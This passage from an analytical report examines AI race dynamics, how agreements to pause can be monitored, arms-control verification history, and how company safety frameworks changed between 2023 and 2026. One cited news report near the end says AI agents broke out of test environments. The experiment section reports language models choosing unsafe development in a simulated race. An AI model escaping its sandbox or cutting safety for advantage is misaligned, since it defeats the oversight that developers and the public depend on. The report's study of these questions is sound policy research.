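These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, since nobody has measured m or the safety levels in them. The missile race is perhaps the most relevant to AI. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme and the United States, believing it was behind, built rapidly. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. An AI company that exaggerates its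 unreleased models could provoke its rivals in the same way.

It is hard to say whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress and feel certain about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to move faster. Learning that a rival is close does the most harm when AI developers believe that a lead of a few months will decide everything. Developers have less reason to cut safety for a lead they expect to keep changing hands.

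Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser can cause one too, both states take more risks, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This case is probably closer to AI development, where several companies deploy powerful models at once.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine firms that would stop if their rivals did, but learn only later whether a rival has stopped.

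Two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Developing the technology risks disaster but using it does not, so the danger ends when both have stopped. They then keep earning profits from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium. At that point, the risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

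Now suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The news is always true, but a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or the news has not arrived. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, and its rival's continued development still exposes it to disaster. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms could also stop together. If the delay is short enough, both firms stop eventually, but each would rather stop second and keep the lead it gains in the meantime, so they may overshoot the stopping point. The limit on this overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster, so faster detection helps in this case.

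### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm uncertain whether its rival is willing to stop under the right conditions or is a "crazy type" that never stops. In their worked example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rate is 1, so disaster strikes after an average of one time unit of racing. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to a firm, both racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74.

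What happens depends on trust, the probability each firm gives to the other being willing to stop. With an average detection delay of two time units, the three zones are:

| Trust | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Willing firms can stop together at once; they may still both race forever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows |

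In the high-trust zone, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most the square of the odds at the zone's boundary divided by the actual odds. With trust of 50%, this upper limit is about 4%.

Faster detection moves these boundaries in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also means a developer loses less by breaking an agreement to stop together and racing on until there is proof that the rival has stopped. The next table shows both effects when trust is about 8%. Each number is the expected value of a plan, including the chance that the rival is unwilling to stop.

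| Average delay | Stop together as agreed | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, waiting for confirmation is too dangerous, so the firms can stop together. With a delay of 1, each firm does better by waiting, so an agreement to stop together fails. Stopping first is also still worth less than racing, so neither firm ever stops. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first is worth more than racing, so one firm can stop, and a willing rival will follow when it finds out.

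The recovery is weak at first. With a delay of 0.5, the formula only limits the chance that two willing firms race forever to at most 90%. Even with immediate detection, the limit is 30%, because each firm may still be waiting for the other to stop first.

Faster detection does this damage only within a fairly narrow range of trust, about 7% to 12% in the worked example. If the hazard is 0.6 and the discount rate 0.5, there is less to gain by stopping, and the range rises to about 65% to 78%. More transparency could therefore hurt firms that trust each other quite a lot, but a large enough improvement in detection would move them out of that range.

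The model also assumes that stopping is permanent, but a company that halts a training run can usually restart it. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of resuming might help firms stop earlier than in their model, but could also sustain a longer race. They further assume that news of a stop is never wrong. If a developer announced a halt but secretly carried on, its rivals would again face the problem of false signals.

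### When players can see everything

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment on how people behave when a race is fully transparent. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. They played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

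The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Each player could see the other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time with the 10% cap, 55.8% with the 60% cap and 56.4% with the 90% cap. A 10% cap is too low to make mutual safety worthwhile, but players still chose unsafe development more than half the time at the higher caps, which are high enough. The difference between the 60% and 90% caps, the comparison planned in advance, was not statistically significant.

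The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that seeing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both findings are associations from exploratory analyses and don't establish causation.

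Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models. Before each choice, a model saw the round number, the risk cap, the public state of the race and the previous moves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people averaged 56%. The models also reacted differently to the risk cap:

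| Players | Unsafe, 10% cap | Unsafe, 60% cap | Unsafe, 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People (from round 2) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Each figure for a model comes from only 20 players. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, almost always chose unsafe development when the risk was low and almost never did when it was high.

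These rates are weak evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real race. Pham and colleagues tested whether another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Across seven models, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

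Neither experiment compared a group of players who saw certain information with a group who didn't, so we can't tell from either whether transparency made the race safer or more dangerous.

### Capability, stopping and oversight

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from using "transparency" to cover different kinds of information. A developer might learn how capable its rival is, whether the rival has stopped, or how well the rival oversees its systems.

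| What a developer sees | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's capability, with no agreement to enforce | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | More dangerous if rivals are close and small leads are decisive; otherwise often safer |
| Rival's capability, when both are supposed to be pacing | Fudenberg and Koh, on hidden models | Makes cheating visible and pacing easier |
| Whether the rival has stopped | Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin* | Usually helps, but can hurt within a band of trust |
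| Rival's oversight | No direct test in an AI race | Unknown |

The conclusions in the first two rows differ, although the information is the same. In Armstrong's model, teams cannot change their capabilities, so a team that sees a rival's capability learns how tempting it is to cut safety but not whether the rival has behaved well. When firms have agreed to develop slowly, an unexpectedly capable model is evidence of a breach, and the other firm can respond. This suggests that AI companies should agree on limits before sharing detailed results from unreleased models, because without limits the results would mainly show them how close the race is.

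The trouble with stopping comes from each firm's chance to wait and see what the other does. An arrangement that made both firms stop at the same moment, with no choice to continue, would remove that chance. News of a stop would then only confirm that the arrangement had worked.

Oversight is the most important factor in quiet defection, and the one with the least evidence. In theory, better signals of a rival's conduct should help competitors cooperate, but they did not clearly do so in the laboratory study by Aoyagi and colleagues.

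The AI-race experiments come closer, because players could see whether their opponents had developed safely. But the experiments can't separate the effect of seeing a rival's oversight from the effect of seeing its capability. An unsafe choice always gained half a step more than a safe one, so players could work out from a company's position how many unsafe choices it had made. No AI developer can infer a rival's oversight from its test scores in this way. A better experiment would let luck affect progress, then show some players only their rival's progress, some only its safety choices, some both, and some neither.

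Such an experiment could also show whether lapses spread when rivals can see them. The players who saw an unsafe move tended to make one themselves. A developer that expects this response may be less willing to cut oversight. But if it cuts oversight anyway, a rival that would have stayed careful if it hadn't known may copy it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Companies may find it difficult to reveal their oversight without revealing how capable their models are. If OpenAI stated that a model had the safeguards for the "Critical" level, it would also tell rivals how advanced the model is. An outside evaluator could report whether a company's safeguards match the level its models have reached, without naming the level. States that worry transparency could weaken them militarily would have the same reason to prefer such a report. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement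 of both the capability and the safeguards, because they couldn't check either themselves.

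## Agreements between states: what inspection must catch and what it may cost

States have faced a similar problem with weapons for about a century. Each wants proof that its rival is keeping an agreement, but neither wants to reveal secrets that would help the other defeat it. Some treaties allowed extensive inspection and others allowed none, which affected how cheating was discovered.

### One treaty without inspectors and two with them

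The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans the development, production, testing and transfer of biological weapons. It has never had a verification regime (UnHerd, 2022). The Soviet Union joined at the outset and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway, partly through a civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to the Jamestown Foundation, President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused it. At the time, foreign governments had no right to inspect the site, so they could suspect a violation but not prove one.

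The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989. Slides from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, list him as the first major defector. According to a longer CISSM (2019) account, President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that the programme existed, but in January 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged "a lag in implementing" the convention.

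Stigler's calculations about leaks suggest that a secret shared by so many people should have come out much sooner. But Soviet scientists could not easily talk to outsiders, and the National Defense University notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that a 900-page history could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

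The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was easier to check. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could miss them and the two sides needed inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the two sides came to accept inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either. The United States then proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of any other missile. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some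 violations, but judged they would see enough.

The INF inspections ended after a set period, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992), American intelligence could count missiles in silos, missiles on submarines and heavy bombers "with virtual certainty", but could not tell how many warheads a missile carried. When the Soviet Union declared in 1990 that all its missiles of one type carried three warheads, the Americans could not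 confirm it. The treaty allowed ten warhead inspections a year, which would help at least with missiles in silos.

Mobile missiles in storage were even harder to verify. The Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures, though he judged there was no hidden stock of several hundred or more. American negotiators had wanted to monitor the factories that made rocket motors, but they gave this up in return for concessions on two American bombers.

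The committee was confident in the treaty largely because the Soviet Union had just collapsed. It wrote that the gaps in monitoring would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been strong and hostile. START is therefore good evidence that inspectors can count large objects, but weaker evidence that counting them is enough to restrain a determined rival.

### Access that also helps an enemy

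Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so rarely limit their weapons. A state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look everywhere, but it usually refuses because the inspectors would also learn things that could help the rival in a war or an arms race.

Their model sets two limits on how open a state can be. The lower limit is the least monitoring that deters cheating. Suppose that a secret arms programme costs k per period and succeeds in that period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let G be the gain from success, and B the benefit of the agreement, which the cheat loses if it is caught or if its new weapons become known. With a discount factor of δ, the agreement deters cheating when

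$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,B \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

With δ = 0.9, B = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.1, monitoring has to detect a secret programme 32% of the time if the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, and 86% of the time if that chance is 20%. Weapons that a state can develop quickly therefore require much closer inspection.

The lower limit also rises as the permitted number of weapons falls, because a few hidden ones then matter more. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) made a similar argument when it criticized the New START treaty of 2010 for having weaker verification than its predecessor, START, although it allowed fewer warheads.

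The upper limit is the most monitoring that the inspected state can safely allow. Beyond it, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or rearm than to keep the agreement. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no agreement is possible.

States can avoid this trade-off if they can watch each other without permission. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

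In Iraq, the trade-off helped cause a war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors at presidential palaces and at the agency that protected Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In the terms of the earlier models, it acted on a false alarm.

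These cases show that the trade-off is a common obstacle to arms control, but it is harder to show that it is the main one. Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on the reasons officials gave, and officials can use secrecy as an excuse. During the INF talks, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Commercial secrecy can have the same effect as military secrecy. According to UnHerd, the United States has blocked most attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention because of private-sector concerns.

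### Technologies with civilian uses, including AI

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this argument to dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian applications. Nearly all technologies do to some extent, so they asked which kinds make agreement hardest. Two properties are important. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, since inspectors need more access when the two look alike. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector who examines one system learns about many others.

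Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

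Nuclear power and weapons programmes can use the same enrichment equipment, so inspectors need to enter civilian plants. States allow this because a visit to a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In biotechnology, civilian and military work can also share equipment, but inspections could reveal unrelated secrets. Of the agreements compared here, only the Biological Weapons Convention faces both problems, and it has no inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says that Russia's many dual-use laboratories still make its compliance difficult to judge.

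Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join that group. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and any differences will lie deep in the code. They suggest that states could restrict how others use AI rather than which systems they have. But they acknowledge that a state could then respond only after a violation had done damage, which would be little help if the damage was catastrophic.

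This judgement may be too pessimistic for some agreements, because it treats AI as a single technology. Coe and Vaynman distinguish two possible nuclear bans. A ban on producing fissile material is relatively easy to check, because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. A ban on turning that material into bombs is much harder to check, because the work is small-scale and quick, and could be done at many military bases.

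Inspectors could audit the large data centres needed to train a frontier model, much as they can audit the production of fissile material. Weakening oversight, like assembling a bomb, is harder to detect, because a developer can stop reviewing its models' work carefully without building or moving anything. Inspectors would have to study the developer's internal records and unreleased models, which would also show them how capable the models are, how the company trains them and where its defences are weak. Like Britain between the wars, a developer with poor safeguards would have a strong reason to keep inspectors out, even if it had no plan to gain an advantage by cheating. States will therefore probably find it easier to verify a pause in training than a promise to oversee models carefully.

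States could get around the trade-off by using a third-party inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side must trust the inspector to report violations honestly and believe that the other side has not infiltrated the inspection team. After what happened in Iraq, a government might suspect infiltration.

### How much detection is enough to deter

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring an agreement to pause frontier AI would need and whether countries would pay for it. The calculation is meant for proposals such as Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, the United States and China stop making their AI more capable from 2035 to 2040 but continue safety research.

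In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out, meaning it advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
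|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring, both countries race. Gan's letters differ from those used earlier, with R now standing for the payoff from a race, which was P before.

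With monitoring, a country that detects a secret advance in time can restart its own programme, and both then get the racing payoff of 1.0. Let q be the probability that this happens. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$2.5 \;\ge\; q\times 1.0+(1-q)\times 3.2$$

This gives q ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. About a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter a country from cheating, because a country that is caught ends up much worse off than if it had cooperated.

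The time available to catch it is the response window, which Gan sets at 12 months. In his calibration, that is how long the country that is behind would need to overtake a leader that had paused. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{12}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0}\;\approx\;0.032$$

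At this rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, so they would usually be too late.

Each country gives up 27m of its payoff in advance for monitoring that produces m findings a month. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing before this deduction, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence requires a lower rate than this, so an agreement is possible. At the lowest rate that deters violations, each country gives up 0.86 and keeps a net payoff of 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

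### Deterrence is not prevention

With a 32% chance of timely detection, a country that tries to break out succeeds 68% of the time. The agreement is safe only if neither government wants to try. Inspectors help by deterring an attempt, but they would probably fail to stop one.

Preventing most breakouts would be much more expensive. To reduce the share of breakouts that succeed to 10%, inspectors would need to make 0.19 findings a month. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, about half of all breakouts would succeed.

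The difference matters because governments may not make the calculation that Gan describes. Deterring a government that valued a successful breakout at 3.6 instead of 3.2 would take a 42% chance of detection, not 32%. A government may also lack control over the people who could cheat. In 1992 the Senate committee worried that Russia's military might be continuing its biological weapons programme against the wishes of civilian leaders. If there is a 10% chance that somebody tries to break out regardless of the incentives, a 32% chance of detection leaves a 6.8% chance of a successful breakout.

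The minimum level of monitoring is also too low if a country doubts that its rival will comply. At that minimum, 0.032 findings a month, a country certain that its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating. If it has any doubt, it does better by cheating, because pausing while a rival advances is the worst outcome. At 0.045 findings a month, it should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 52% likely to comply. But given the cost of monitoring, joining the agreement is worthwhile only if it thinks that likelihood is at least 84%. Gan notes that a race remains an equilibrium even after both countries have signed.

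### Whether anyone acts on a finding

In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breakout will restart its programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting 0.6. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that governments behave this way. It argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

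The agreement could fail if a government were even occasionally reluctant to act on its findings. If it acted on only half of them, inspectors would need a 64% chance of detecting a breakout in time. That would take 0.084 findings a month, more than either country would accept. With these payoffs, a government has to act on about two-thirds of its findings, and it has to act quickly. More than two years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission, so a government that waited for its rival to confess would miss a 12-month window.

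Greater danger can make the threat of retaliation less believable. The risks in the payoff table are lower than those in the scenario from which Gan takes his technical assumptions, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and cooperation through a three-year pause carries 2.3%. With those figures, the leading country would rather stay paused and let its rival get ahead than race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. Greater danger helped cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms by discouraging cheating, but here it also discourages the leading country from responding to cheating.

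Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, reach a more optimistic conclusion partly because they assume that a detected violation always leads to a race. In their model, cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance of catastrophe in a race, and v is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, an agreement is stable when

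$$U(1-d)\,v<1$$

If winning is worth U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state would need at least a 74% chance of winning to be tempted to defect. Aarne and Petrie think rapid detection could plausibly keep a defector's chance below that. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, so a small head start could tempt a government that cares a great deal about dominance. They acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to catastrophe, which can make racing more attractive than their model suggests.

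### A window that shrinks

The response window depends on how the trailing country makes progress. In Gan's calibration, that country initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, so it slows down as it catches up. If it had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterrence would then require 0.087 findings a month, a level of monitoring that neither country would pay for. Close rivals therefore need cheaper monitoring before they can begin an agreement.

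The window also shrinks during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while AI capabilities stay frozen, so a country catches up faster the later it starts cheating. It needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same safety research, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would be safer and could last 25.5 months.

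### What the price leaves out

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations and says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. The payoff from breaking out also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In his calibration, a country that started cheating on the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first.

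He also assumes that every finding is true. Suppose instead that each window carries a chance F that a false finding restarts the race. If this is equally likely whether or not a country is cheating, deterrence requires the same rate of true findings, but the gain from cooperation falls from 1.5 to 1.5(1−F). The agreement is no longer worthwhile when F is above about 43%. False alarms would do serious harm at much lower rates. If F is 20%, the chance of catastrophe under the agreement rises from 10% to 16%, even though both countries are complying.

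The most important omission from Gan's model may be the harm that inspectors' access does to security, which he says lies outside it. He counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman consider this expense usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war, and they see what the inspectors learn as the larger drawback.

Closer inspection would make cheating easier to detect, but if it reveals a country's weaknesses, a rival may have more to gain by breaking out of the agreement. With Gan's numbers, once that payoff rises from 3.2 to a little over 3.9, no level of monitoring is both strong enough to deter cheating and acceptable to the countries. The sensor at the missile factory avoided this problem because it could identify a banned missile without revealing anything about the others. An agreement on AI oversight would need an equally narrow test of whether people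 were checking a model's work properly.

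## Company safety frameworks and the laws that require them

No treaty requires AI developers to admit inspectors, so rivals and governments learn about a company's oversight mostly from documents that the company writes itself. The most important is its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which tests and safeguards its models require. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading developers published frameworks and then weakened several of the promises in them. Over the same period, California, New York and the European Union passed laws that require such documents.

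### A promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable of helping someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic hoped rivals would copy the policy, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones.

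These promises were public, but only Anthropic could check whether it was keeping them. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports lapses it found when reviewing its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. Outsiders would probably never have discovered these lapses on their own, so by reporting them Anthropic gave its rivals more evidence against it than they would have against a company that kept larger failures secret.

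In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause, giving three main reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). First, its tests did not give clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, Anthropic thought that no single company could provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the strongest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

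These reasons rested on an argument about competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco note that the change came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over Anthropic's restrictions on military use, though they found no clear link between the two.

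A player who fears the sucker's payoff reasons this way, and the reasoning may be correct. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". A firm in Green and Porter's cartel keeps to the agreement until the price falls below the trigger, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected rivals to be careless later. If every developer reasoned this way, an agreement could collapse before anyone broke it.

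The original promise was also less firm than many people believed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not following similar ones.

Removing the pause was an open retreat, but other public changes were easier to miss. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

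### Waiting for rivals, and the burden of proof

Anthropic replaced the pause with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it has matched their precautions. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

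OpenAI had adopted a different kind of condition in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Adding the clause was a public retreat, and any use of it will also be public if OpenAI keeps its word.

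These two policies treat missing evidence in opposite ways. OpenAI's clause resembles a trigger strategy because the company keeps its requirements until a bad signal appears. The signal is a public release, which OpenAI and its rivals would all see, though they might disagree about whether the safeguards were comparable. The clause does not cover a competitor that runs a dangerous model only internally.

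Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires it to wait only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. Suppose there are four relevant competitors, all careful, and each has an independent 80% chance of producing such evidence. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If two equally careful companies both adopted this rule and neither could prove its care to the other, neither would have to wait.

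The rule does give rivals a reason to be more open, because a company that proves it is cautious can help oblige Anthropic to be equally cautious. Anthropic hopes for this effect and writes that such commitments may help if other developers also invest in demonstrating their safety.

### What employees and testers reported

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models, after previously allowing months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some of those testing its o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

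OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what used to take a person a week, but it may miss the kind of problem that testers found two months into testing GPT-4.

A rival reading the article would have to judge how often such reports appear about companies that have only become more efficient. Suppose a real cut in safety testing leads to such a report 50% of the time, and a harmless efficiency gain leads to one 10% of the time. A rival that had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a real cut at about 83%. If testers complain whenever they have less time, the report is much weaker evidence of a real cut. It is also unclear whether shorter testing broke any promise, because OpenAI had not committed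 to a minimum testing period.

Companies influence how many people could make such a report. Before July 2026, Anthropic had to show its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must show them to at least 200 employees, while staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. By Stigler's formula for leaks, if each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of speaking out about a serious problem, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Anthropic also promises not to impose contracts that would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly, which should make each employee more likely to speak out.

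### Late disclosure and a public report card

According to a Reuters story republished by HeadTopics as *California Attorney General Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken out of test environments. In some cases they did so only after independent researchers had found out. In September 2026 OpenAI published new rules for disclosing such incidents, and said it would lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

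The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety in its AI Safety Index. No company scored above C+ in the Summer 2026 edition, according to WBUR. For the 2025 editions, the institute collected evidence on more than 30 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then graded each company.

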